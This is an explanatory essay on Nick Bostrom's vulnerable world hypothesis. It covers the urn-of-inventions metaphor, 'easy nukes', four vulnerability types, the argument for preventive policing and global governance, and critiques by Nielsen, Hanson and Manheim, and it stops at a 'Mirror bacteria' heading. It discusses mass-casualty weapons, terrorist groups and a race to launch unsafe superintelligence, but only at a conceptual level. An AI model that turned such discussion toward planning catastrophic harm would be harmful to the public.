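# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for preventive global governance

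## What the vulnerable world hypothesis says

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better able to police individuals and coordinate states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named and defined the hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in the journal *Global Policy*. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that many earlier writers had discussed the underlying worry, but he knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's.

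If the hypothesis is true, general protection would require surveillance close enough to stop almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, and some authority able to overrule states on matters of their own security. Most people have good reasons to fear both. Bostrom does not assert that the hypothesis is true or recommend these remedies outright. He argues about what would follow if it were true, so its exact conditions matter.

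### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls and has benefited greatly so far, with incomes, living standards and life expectancy all rising over the last two centuries. It has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck because nobody has been choosing balls with much care. He adds that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. The nearest historical cases involve other people's inventions, such as the European ships and weapons that were something like a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia.

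Bostrom uses "technology" very broadly, counting scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques and even ideologies as balls in the urn. That makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because a black ball need not be a machine. It also makes the obvious remedy, to stop drawing balls, much harder, because people would have to give up nearly all inventive activity.

Chris Anderson, the head of TED, objected in a 2019 conversation with Bostrom (transcript on the subtitling site Amara) that an urn with fixed contents can make the future look settled in advance, when surely today's decisions determine which balls come out. Bostrom replied that if people keep inventing, they will eventually draw all the balls. He said this assumes only a weak kind of technological determinism, the kind that explains why no society has both flint axes and jet planes. How people use a technology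 still depends on their choices, but the argument needs only modest assumptions about those choices, for instance that among millions of people a few would choose destruction.

The paper also refines the urn metaphor. A ball's texture may hint at its colour, so inventors can have some idea of what they are about to draw. Strings may connect the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. And many inventors draw from the urn at once, competing for money and reputation. These changes matter for policy because if every colour came as a complete surprise, as in the original metaphor, nobody could sensibly try to slow dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones.

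### "Easy nukes"

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from that idea turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both extremely hard to produce. Bostrom asks what Szilard, or anyone else, could have done if it had only taken passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

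Szilard could first try secrecy, but other physicists are bound to have the same insight. Few will listen if he asks them to stop publishing without telling them why, and explaining would spread the knowledge he wants to contain. Meanwhile, as physics advances, the discovery takes less and less skill, until any inventive science student can make it.

Suppose Szilard goes to the government with Albert Einstein's help, as he did in real life, and President Roosevelt manages to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Roosevelt cannot tell the public why, which makes the ban hard to defend in politics or in court. The authorities close university departments and dismiss their staff and students, who now have time to wonder what danger led to the ban. Some of them work it out. A few of those tell colleagues to impress them, or publish because they think the ban is wrong. Employees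 of the secret laboratories accidentally reveal information, and spies carry the secret abroad, where scientists would eventually have found it anyway.

If each of *n* people who know a secret has an independent chance *p* of publishing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 people and a 1 per cent chance each, that is about 95 per cent. Bostrom and two co-authors had earlier described a version of this problem as the "unilateralist's curse". When many well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who misjudges the situation most badly tends to decide the outcome for everyone.

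The remaining option is to control the materials. A government could not eliminate metal, but it could ban glass production and seize batteries and magnets. The public would probably support this after nuclear explosions had destroyed a few cities. But shards of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time, and some people would have hidden their batteries. In the meantime, nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities. Survivors would live without electricity under a regime of informants, police raids and summary executions for possession of glass. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. Even then, the danger would return as soon as a recovering society relearned how to make sheet glass and generate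 electric current.

Anderson also objected to the physics, questioning whether Earth would have stayed stable long enough for life to evolve if nuclear explosions were that easy. Bostrom answered that some things, such as a stack of ten blocks, are easy to make on purpose but almost never arise by chance. Nielsen develops the same reply. Even over billions of years, random processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the physics can go straight to a dangerous one. The planet's long survival is therefore poor evidence against catastrophes that require design, though it is decent evidence against those that could happen by chance.

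Nielsen adds a calculation that makes the real margin look thinner than one might expect. At a wholesale price of about five cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion costs on the order of $50,000. The obstacle to building a nuclear weapon was, and still is, that the fissile material is difficult to make, not that the energy is hard to obtain. Physicists could not have known that this obstacle would exist before they had done the relevant work.

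### The definition

Stated precisely, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives this condition three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intervene in real time reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
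2. Limited capacity for global governance. States have no dependable mechanism for solving coordination problems among themselves, particularly where they see vital security interests at stake.
3. Diverse motivations. The world contains a large number of actors, both people and states, with a recognizably human range of motives. Many of them act largely out of self-interest. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

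Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's condition is broader because it also includes states' limited control over the people within them. Every state forbids murder, but murders still happen. A society can survive that failure rate with today's weapons, but it might not if much more destructive ones were in private hands.

Nielsen finds the definition very interesting because its first two features describe a civilization mostly by what it lacks. The definition also strikes Nielsen as somewhat problematic because words like "governance" might have no clear meaning for beings very unlike humans, though this hardly matters for a claim about our own world. Because the condition is defined by what is missing, a civilization can leave the semi-anarchic default condition in many ways, and the definition doesn't distinguish decent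 ones, such as a federation of democracies with very good inspectors, from horrible ones, such as a worldwide police state.

How far the world must move to have moved "sufficiently" depends on the particular technology, and Bostrom gives no general threshold. A weapon that takes a well-equipped team several years to build might require modest changes, while one that any adult could build in an afternoon would require enormous ones.

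"Devastation" means a destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. In a world of just over eight billion people, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. Bostrom compares the GDP threshold with the Great Depression, when world output dropped by no more than about 15 per cent and largely recovered within a few years.

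These events would be terrible, but they fall well short of extinction. Bostrom also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the end of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanent damage to its prospects. He uses the lower bar because he wants to know whether staying in the semi-anarchic default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes needed to leave it, and a disaster could be that bad without killing everyone. Someone deeply suspicious of state surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if the alternative were the occasional destruction of a whole region, and someone who values national sovereignty might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

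Lowering the threshold makes the hypothesis more probable but also lowers the stakes. Bostrom acknowledged the effect on probability when he told Anderson that the estimate depends on where one puts the threshold. A civilization can recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, so there is less reason to risk a remedy that might itself go permanently wrong. A defender of the argument cannot claim both the higher probability that this definition allows and the higher stakes of a ball that *destroys* its inventors. The lower threshold also makes natural disasters more relevant to the comparison. Bostrom thinks it plausible that technological dangers are greater than natural ones, but concedes that the case is less clear at this threshold than at the existential one.

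A vulnerable world can still avoid catastrophe, and its vulnerability may be temporary. In "easy nukes", the dangerous period begins with the discovery and ends if someone develops an affordable defence, or if technology regresses so far that people can no longer make the bombs. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable, but it may still be possible to stabilize it. In Bostrom's usage, this means changing the world order enough that the vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe.

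### Four types of vulnerability

The typology sorts vulnerabilities by what would cause the destruction, and it does more than any other part of the paper to connect dangers with remedies.

#### Type-1: mass destruction becomes easy

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. The main example is the "easy nukes" scenario, in which hundreds of people could each destroy a city without needing to coordinate. A single bomber could not bring down civilization, because planting bombs in hundreds of cities would still be very hard. The size of the residual and whether its members would obtain such a weapon are empirical questions.

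The easier a weapon is to make and use, the less destructive each use has to be to reach the threshold. If each bomb killed a million people, about 1,200 would have to go off to reach it by deaths alone, though the loss of a few hundred large cities might well halve world output before then. A weapon that killed a billion or more people would have to be used successfully only about once.

Bostrom uses two cases to show what counts as a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. This would make a well-funded terrorist group much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom thinks it might not quite qualify. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the people and the effort are the same, but the product is a pathogen that can kill billions after release at a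 single point. This does qualify, because one success anywhere would be enough and Bostrom expects that some group would succeed within a few years.

The remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is preventive policing, a state's ability to detect and stop almost every attempt at a gravely illegal act before it succeeds. Punishment does not deter people who do not mind being caught. Where one release could kill billions, every country needs this kind of policing, because a single state without it leaves everyone else exposed. Compelling that state to adopt it requires effective global governance, meaning a reliable way to solve the gravest coordination problems between states, even against what they see as their vital interests.

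#### Type-2a: powerful actors have reasons to destroy

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can cause civilization-devastating harm and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", starts from the Cold War. Many nuclear strategists believe that the superpowers' rivalry became more stable by the mid-1960s, once each side had weapons that could survive an attack and strike back. Missile submarines were especially important because an attacker could not expect to find them all.

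Suppose that submarines were easy to track, that warheads were so fragile that one explosion could destroy others over a wide radius, and that nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. The side that fired first would survive more or less intact, or believe it would, and the other side would perish. War could then start even if neither government wanted it. If peace is worth 1 to each side, being struck is worth 0, and striking first is worth 0.8, then waiting is worth 1 minus the probability that the other side attacks. A government therefore does better by striking once it puts that probability above 20 per cent. Each government knows that the other can make the same calculation, which gives both a reason to raise their estimates. With secure retaliation, the value of striking first drops close to zero, and only near-certainty of an attack could justify it.

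In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter 2021 version of the argument for the magazine *Aeon*, Bostrom and van der Merwe make the scenario worse by supposing that the weapons are also easy to hide. An arms treaty would then offer no way out, because neither side could check that the other was keeping to it.

Policing individuals does nothing about this, since the dangerous actors are the states that run the police. Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic control might make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda. Type-2a vulnerabilities call for effective global governance. An authority that could enforce its orders would prohibit the weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary, or perhaps keep its own arsenal against states that cheat.

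#### Type-2b: many small harms add up

Type-2b also works through incentives, but here many actors each have reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is civilizational devastation. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so emissions that would actually warm the planet by about 3 degrees by 2100 warm it by 15 or 20. Bostrom worsens the scenario with more abundant fossil fuels, costlier clean energy, and perhaps a long quiet phase before temperatures suddenly climb. The devastation comes from people driving and heating their homes as they do now, though none of them could wreck the climate alone.

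Anderson doubted that humanity would sit still in the face of 10 degrees of warming. "I wouldn't bet on it," Bostrom replied.

Type-1 and Type-2 vulnerabilities differ in how common the motive is. Only a very unusual person would destroy a city knowing he would suffer greatly for it, so the ability has to spread widely before such people are sure to have it. In both kinds of Type-2 vulnerability, ordinary motives are enough. Car emissions, for example, would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive chose to.

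Effective global governance is again the main remedy, because some states would prefer to let others bear the cost of cutting emissions. Intensive surveillance is mostly unnecessary because emissions build up slowly, governments can penalize polluters afterwards, and it does no great harm if a few escape punishment. But Bostrom imagines exceptions that could require much closer control of individuals, such as a "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join it and so keeps growing, or an invention that lets criminal enterprises expand far beyond their present limits.

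#### Type-0: an accident nobody foresees

The last type, a Type-0 vulnerability, is a technology with a hidden risk that makes inadvertent devastation the default result of discovering it, even without ill will or bad incentives. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance completely negligible. The remaining worry is that their analysis could contain a mistake.

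American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute, and the other contributed more. In 1942, Edward Teller had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and colleagues had correctly calculated that it would not. Bostrom uses the name "Castle Bravissimo" for a hypothetical world in which scientists made a similar mistake in that calculation, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, ended all life on Earth.

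Bostrom argues that if the Manhattan Project had ignited the atmosphere, the catastrophe would not have been entirely an accident. Suppose the scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. If they had been acting for humanity as a whole, they would surely have waited. But they feared a German bomb, and Hitler might not have stopped for a 1 per cent risk, so they might well have gone ahead. The catastrophe would then have come partly from a race, with the Manhattan Project imposing a risk on everyone else for a strategic reason. This makes it a Type-2a vulnerability in which the harm is probabilistic.

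Bostrom therefore narrows Type-0 to cases in which the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. "Surprising strangelets" fits this definition better than "Castle Bravissimo", but not perfectly, since national prestige may lead governments to fund more particle physics than their citizens would choose.

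The same test explains how Bostrom classifies the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a note on "Castle Bravissimo", he describes a leading developer who must either launch a system before it is safe or give up the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. This is a Type-2a case because competition drives the developer to launch, even though the system may then do the damage by accident. If a developer with no rivals launched an unsafe system through honest miscalculation, that would be a Type-0 case. The distinction matters in practice because an enforceable agreement between developers would remove the first danger but not the second.

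The proposed remedies are also weakest against Type-0 vulnerabilities. Preventive policing intercepts people who break the law, but in these cases nobody has broken it. Global governance addresses coordination failures, which Type-0 excludes by definition. More caution and better risk assessment by whoever acts first would help, but only if less cautious people do not follow close behind. Effective global governance could at least hold those people back. Bostrom allows that leaders with great powers of surveillance might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions of this sort. Bostrom and van der Merwe omit Type-0 from their version.

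### The argument in four premises

The list of possible remedies is already implicit in the definition. Devastation follows if development continues while policing stays limited, global governance stays limited and motives stay diverse. Protection therefore has to come from removing one or more of those conditions: restricting technology, changing what people want, building up preventive policing, or establishing effective global governance. Bostrom argues largely by elimination. Spelled out as premises, which the paper itself does not do, the argument runs as follows:

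1. The vulnerable world hypothesis is likely enough to matter.
2. Milder measures, such as restricting research, changing motives, keeping secrets, controlling materials, deterring attackers and taking more care, give no general protection.
3. Preventive policing and effective global governance together would protect against most vulnerabilities.
4. These capacities take a long time to build, and some vulnerabilities may give little warning, so the world would have to prepare them before the danger is visible.

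The conclusion is that there is a pro tanto reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations can outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

The second premise depends on the word "general". Bostrom thinks milder measures can help, and advises anyone who wants to act to start with them, especially in biotechnology. They include tracking dangerous materials, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, and having a few supervised providers make DNA to order instead of selling the machines to everyone. Each of these protects against some black balls, but none would have stopped people from making the nuclear bomb in his thought experiment, which needs only glass, metal and a battery. A critic can accept all this and still argue that a good set of partial measures would make the world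 safe enough. That dispute is more about what the urn contains than about logic.

The word "most" matters in the third premise because of the trouble with Type-0. The premise is also narrower than it sounds. For policing, Bostrom's reasoning supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. For global governance, it supports only the capacity to settle disputes in which failure would mean civilizational devastation. It doesn't support a world body that sets tax rates, for example. In another respect, the premise is alarmingly permissive. Bostrom and van der Merwe define effective global governance as a world order with a single decision-making entity, which they call a "singleton", and they accept that this could be a world government, a sufficiently dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom says bluntly that,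 as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

The fourth premise is a response to the objection that preventive measures can wait until a black ball is in sight. Bostrom's example is a biology laboratory that publishes a result and a blogger who, days later, explains how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. No government could design, build and test a surveillance system in the time left, and international agreements take even longer. The superpowers lived for decades under a nuclear threat that neither side disputed, yet they managed only limited disarmament. Bostrom does note a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol, through which states dealt with the destruction of the ozone layer. He also limits the premise, saying that surveillance would have to come first "in some scenarios". If a danger became apparent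 through the destruction of one or two cities, the political will for drastic measures would form quickly, though the means might not follow as fast.

The proportionality in the conclusion is a fair first approximation, but the probability should be divided by type of vulnerability. If every black ball in the urn were a Type-2a technology, the hypothesis would be true but would give almost no reason to watch private citizens. The case for preventive policing grows particularly with the probability of Type-1 vulnerabilities, while the case for global governance grows mainly with the probability of Types 2a and 2b. The definition also leaves out some worlds that are nearly as bad, because it requires devastation to be "extremely likely". A technology with a 40 per cent chance of devastating civilization would not make the hypothesis true, but it would give much of the same reason to act. Nielsen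 similarly places the hypothesis at one end of a continuum. At the other end is his proposed "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable are extremely unlikely to arise, even in the semi-anarchic default condition.

### What Bostrom does not claim

A pro tanto reason counts in favor of something but can be outweighed. For example, someone can have a real reason to take a job and still be right to refuse it. Bostrom states that he has not settled in the paper whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable all things considered, and that he says almost nothing about their drawbacks because those are already well known. The omission should not be taken as a sign that the objections are weak. One drawback he does mention is that stronger social control could protect despotic regimes from rebellion. In the conversation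 with Anderson, Bostrom stressed the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of both surveillance and global governance.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's statement that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and treats it as open advocacy of such a system, at least for anyone who assumes that such black balls exist. That reading goes too far, because someone can call surveillance necessary for a goal without recommending it, since the goal may not justify the surveillance. But the misreading is understandable. Bostrom ends the paper by telling readers who could influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental change in those areas may be the only general way to make civilization safe, and a reader may reasonably take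 that as some encouragement.

Bostrom has since rejected the charge. In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had named the paper's imaginary surveillance collar the "freedom tag" to bring out its Orwellian character. He said his gut sympathies were with individuals against the state apparatus, but he was "more on the agnostic end" about what would actually make the future go best.

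Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he writes in the paper that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. When Anderson asked whether ours is a vulnerable world, Bostrom said that it was hard to say, because the urn might well contain both black balls and "golden" ones that would protect against them, and he did not know in which order they would come out. In the podcast, he said black balls were most likely to come from things that AI makes possible before it reaches superintelligence, such as a tool for designing biological weapons, or automated propaganda and surveillance that disrupt the way societies work. In February 2026, in Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he judged that AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization. He was less sure about information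 systems such as social media, because the damage they do might be far advanced before anyone could see it clearly.

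## Whether such technologies exist and who would use them

Nobody can look inside Bostrom's urn, so any estimate of how likely a black ball is has to rest on indirect arguments. People who take the danger seriously mostly argue that past inventions could easily have turned out to be more dangerous. Their critics argue that individuals do not seem to have become much more destructive so far. For Type-1 vulnerabilities, where a technology makes mass destruction easy, the danger also depends on whether anyone would choose to use it.

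### Why a black ball is plausible

Nuclear weapons are hard to make mostly because fissile material is hard to produce, which nothing guaranteed and few people could have predicted. By Nielsen's figures, the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. For a state that has already built the industry, the weapons are cheap for the destruction they cause. Nielsen estimates that the American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne of yield in 2023 dollars, including research and testing. The difficulty of producing fissile material is therefore the main reason these weapons have stayed out of private hands.

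Expertise did not help much in foreseeing the danger either. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, but he insisted the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks the mistake was natural, because the idea that two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city sounds absurd to anyone who doesn't know the physics.

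Nielsen takes this further with a thought experiment about a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where much of the sand consists of magnesium grains thinly coated in inert magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and keep burning with the oxygen this releases. If someone made a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, the grains would ignite and the fire would spread across the sand, consuming everything in its path. The inhabitants would need to know a good deal of chemistry to imagine this, but any of them could do it once they had that knowledge.

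Nielsen has done only some basic checks on how magnesium behaves, not the detailed calculations. The example also requires a planet where neither lightning nor a meteor has ever ignited the sand. Still, it shows that a world can be vulnerable while looking safe to the people living in it, and that learning more can remove their protection. It illustrates his point that people can find dangers through understanding that they would miss by chance. It does not show how probable such a trap is on Earth.

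He also used to think that the laws of physics and a civilization's existing technology determined whether there are cheap ways to cause a catastrophe. He now thinks that accidents of history matter too. For instance, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on which immune systems it encounters.

Bostrom's remaining reason is that people can invent but cannot un-invent, so the risk from each new discovery adds to the risk from all the earlier ones. In a simple model, a record of harmless inventions gives little assurance over the long run. Suppose that every invention has the same unknown chance of being a black ball, and that at the start every value of that chance was equally likely. After *N* harmless inventions, the probability that the next *m* will all be harmless is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *m* + 1). When *N* is large, this is close to 1 for the next invention but only about one half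 for the next *N* inventions. The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, and someone who began by thinking black balls very rare would get a much higher probability. The model also treats all inventions alike, though some, such as new kinds of reactor, are presumably riskier than others.

The record may be biased, because nobody survives an extinction to write it down. This bias matters less at Bostrom's threshold, because most people would survive a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity and would remember it.

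### The missing trend

In a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) granted that Bostrom does not claim our world is vulnerable. Hanson was replying to a broader belief, common among people in technology, that individuals and small groups can do increasing damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, hacking or financial crashes. He had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these means.

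He added to the post a 2012 assertion by the technology writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also added a remark by Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. A commenter under the post fairly objected that measuring lethality per dollar overlooks thieves, who pay nothing for a weapon's construction.

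If individuals had grown steadily more dangerous for two centuries, that would have been good evidence for the hypothesis. Nobody seems to have shown such a trend, which should lower one's confidence in the hypothesis somewhat. But the argument doesn't need a gradual trend, because in "easy nukes" the damage done by individuals would not have risen until the week of the discovery. Hanson's point is therefore stronger against the claim that the danger is already building up than against the claim that a sudden jump is possible.

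Hanson also suspects that very unlikely, extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Some of these scenarios call for more government and others for less, and he sees no good way to weigh them against each other. He also thinks that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the policy response to fears about nanotechnology. These are reasons to be careful about drawing conclusions from the hypothesis, but they don't bear on whether it is true.

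### Friendly worlds

For most of his life, Nielsen assumed the opposite of the vulnerable world hypothesis without quite noticing it. He believed that science does good on balance, that people should pursue it aggressively, and that governments should restrict only particular harmful uses, as when they ban leaded petrol and asbestos but not the basic chemistry behind them. This policy makes sense if one accepts his Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to arise.

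Nielsen deliberately does not define his hypothesis as the negation of Bostrom's, because the negation would be true of a world in which disaster was merely quite likely, and such a world would not be friendly. This leaves a large middle ground between the two hypotheses, so rejecting Bostrom's is not enough to justify accepting Nielsen's.

Nielsen complains that many technology enthusiasts treat a friendly world as obvious and don't argue for it. He concedes that the assumption was sensible when even medium-scale destruction was hard, but he thinks the last hundred years of science should make people doubt it. He also acknowledges that neither the friendly world hypothesis nor the vulnerable world hypothesis can be tested in the usual way. A cheap technology that wiped everyone out would refute the friendly one, but even that would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. People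 rely instead on intuitions from their own training. Physicists have seen simple rules produce shocking results, such as chain reactions, more often than economists have.

A better argument for a friendly world is that defence usually catches up. The best example comes from Nielsen, who uses it for a different purpose. Fire is dangerous, but much less so in a society with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building laws. How destructive a technology is depends on everything around it, so any judgement of a new invention has to account for how the rest of the world may change.

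Bostrom accepts that defenses can catch up, since he says a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. But he questions whether protection always comes, and gives nuclear weapons as an example of a case where it may not. Protection may also come too late. Cities burned for centuries before firefighting became effective, and people could learn from those fires because no single one threatened civilization. An epidemic that killed billions within a year would leave no time to learn this way. So the argument that defenses catch up, though strong for harms that come in small doses, is weak for harms that arrive all at once.

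### A fragile world

David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that even if the urn contains no black balls, the accumulation of white and grey balls could be enough to bring down civilization. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

He starts with a system that needs all of its *N* components. If component *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ). With ten components that each fail 1 per cent of the time, this is about 10 per cent, and with a hundred, about 63 per cent. An old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellites, chip factories, remote servers and ordering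 software, and all its neighbours depend on the same ones.

Manheim's argument rests on three assumptions, and he says that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

1. In at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, new technology keeps trading resilience for efficiency.
2. Economic growth does not make resources so abundant that everyone can easily afford backups.
3. Weak points stay hard to find, so that some failures come as a surprise.

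Fragile systems could lead to the collapse of civilization only if three other conditions held. People must be unable to go back to simpler systems, because they have thrown out the old equipment and the workers who knew how to use it have retired. Failures must be rare enough that the systems become far too complex for anyone to repair. Failures must also spread from one system to another, or hit many systems at once because they share a dependency.

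Some of these conditions clearly hold in some industries. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Manheim also cites research on manufacturing, health care and consumer goods firms, which found that 12 to 13 per cent of a firm's direct suppliers relied on the same supplier one step further back. He expects companies to spend too little on resilience, because a failing firm bears only its own losses while the damage spreads to others. Moderate spending may even make things worse, because it prevents the small failures that would have exposed the problem while complexity keeps growing.

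Manheim offers a plausible mechanism and some small examples of it, but this evidence falls far short of the conclusion. The car industry survived its paint shortage. Manheim notes that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be, and he thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. The simple formula also leaves out backups and substitutes, which keep most real systems running.

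Manheim presents his fragile world as a special case of Bostrom's hypothesis, and it does fit the definition, since Bostrom's "a set of capabilities" can mean many ordinary technologies as well as one terrible one. Because the danger comes from many firms each adding a little, it looks like a Type-2b vulnerability. The fragile world therefore supports the first premise by adding another way for it to be true. But of Bostrom's remedies, Manheim thinks that restrictions on technology and effective global governance could plausibly help, while preventive policing would not, because nobody in this scenario is trying to do harm. Someone who considered fragility the most likely route to collapse would spend money on spare capacity and see little point in watching citizens.

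### How many people would do it

Type-1 vulnerabilities depend on the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, one in a million is about 8,200. If each could destroy a city and kill a million people, roughly one in seven would have to succeed for the deaths to reach 15 per cent of humanity.

The figure is Bostrom's judgement, unsupported by measurement. He argues that people vary so much that for any action, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction would take it. He lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity among the possible motives, and expects more people to think of the act once somebody has done it. In a note he compares such people to malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom, but accepts that far fewer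 people would use a nuclear weapon.

That list covers more people than the word "apocalyptic" suggests. In the "easy nukes" scenario, civilization could end without anyone wanting it to, if many people each wanted to destroy one city. Someone who released a pathogen that could kill billions, however, would probably also be killing their own family and followers. People who want everyone dead must be rarer than people who would bomb a city they hate. One in a million may therefore be too high an estimate for the pathogen, though a single person could cause that catastrophe.

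Bostrom names two groups, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. Both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. Aum had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and between 1990 and 1995 it attempted several attacks with botulinum cultures and anthrax, all of which failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001 with hijacked airliners. It is not clear that either group wanted to kill everyone. Al-Qaeda had political aims, which give a group some reason to leave people alive, and Aum's leader told his followers that they would survive the coming Armageddon. The two cases show that organized groups will seek weapons of mass destruction, and that money and scientists do not ensure success. We can't tell from them whether the apocalyptic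 residual is one person in a million or one in a hundred million.

A common objection is that very few people have both the motive and the competence. If a weapon requires skills that one person in a thousand has, and members of the residual are as likely as anyone else to have them, only about 8 of the 8,200 people could use it. If each of those has a one in a hundred chance of succeeding, the expected number of successes is 0.08. That is far from a threat to civilization if the weapon destroys one city, but for a pathogen that kills billions it means about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. The risk also returns as new people with the same wishes grow up.

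The real numbers could well be lower. People bent on destruction may be less likely than others to finish scientific training or work patiently for years. Tasks that need a team are harder still, since five one-in-a-million people will not easily find each other unless a cult or movement gathers them. But a Type-1 technology is by definition easy to use. If one person in ten had the skill, the 8 would become 820. The objection is therefore a good explanation of why such attacks have failed so far, but it holds only while the technology stays difficult.

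Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that the exact size of the residual matters less than one might expect. He is very unsure how many attackers a black ball would require, so he spreads his estimate roughly evenly over several orders of magnitude. He therefore estimates that halving the residual would remove perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk. Those figures fit a spread of three to six orders of magnitude, since a factor of two is about 0.3 of one order. On the same spread, a residual ten times smaller, at one in ten million or 820 people, would lower the risk by between a sixth and a third. All this assumes that weapons needing only a handful of users are about as likely as ones needing thousands, which a critic who thinks no individual will ever be able to kill a billion people has no reason to accept.

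### Mirror bacteria

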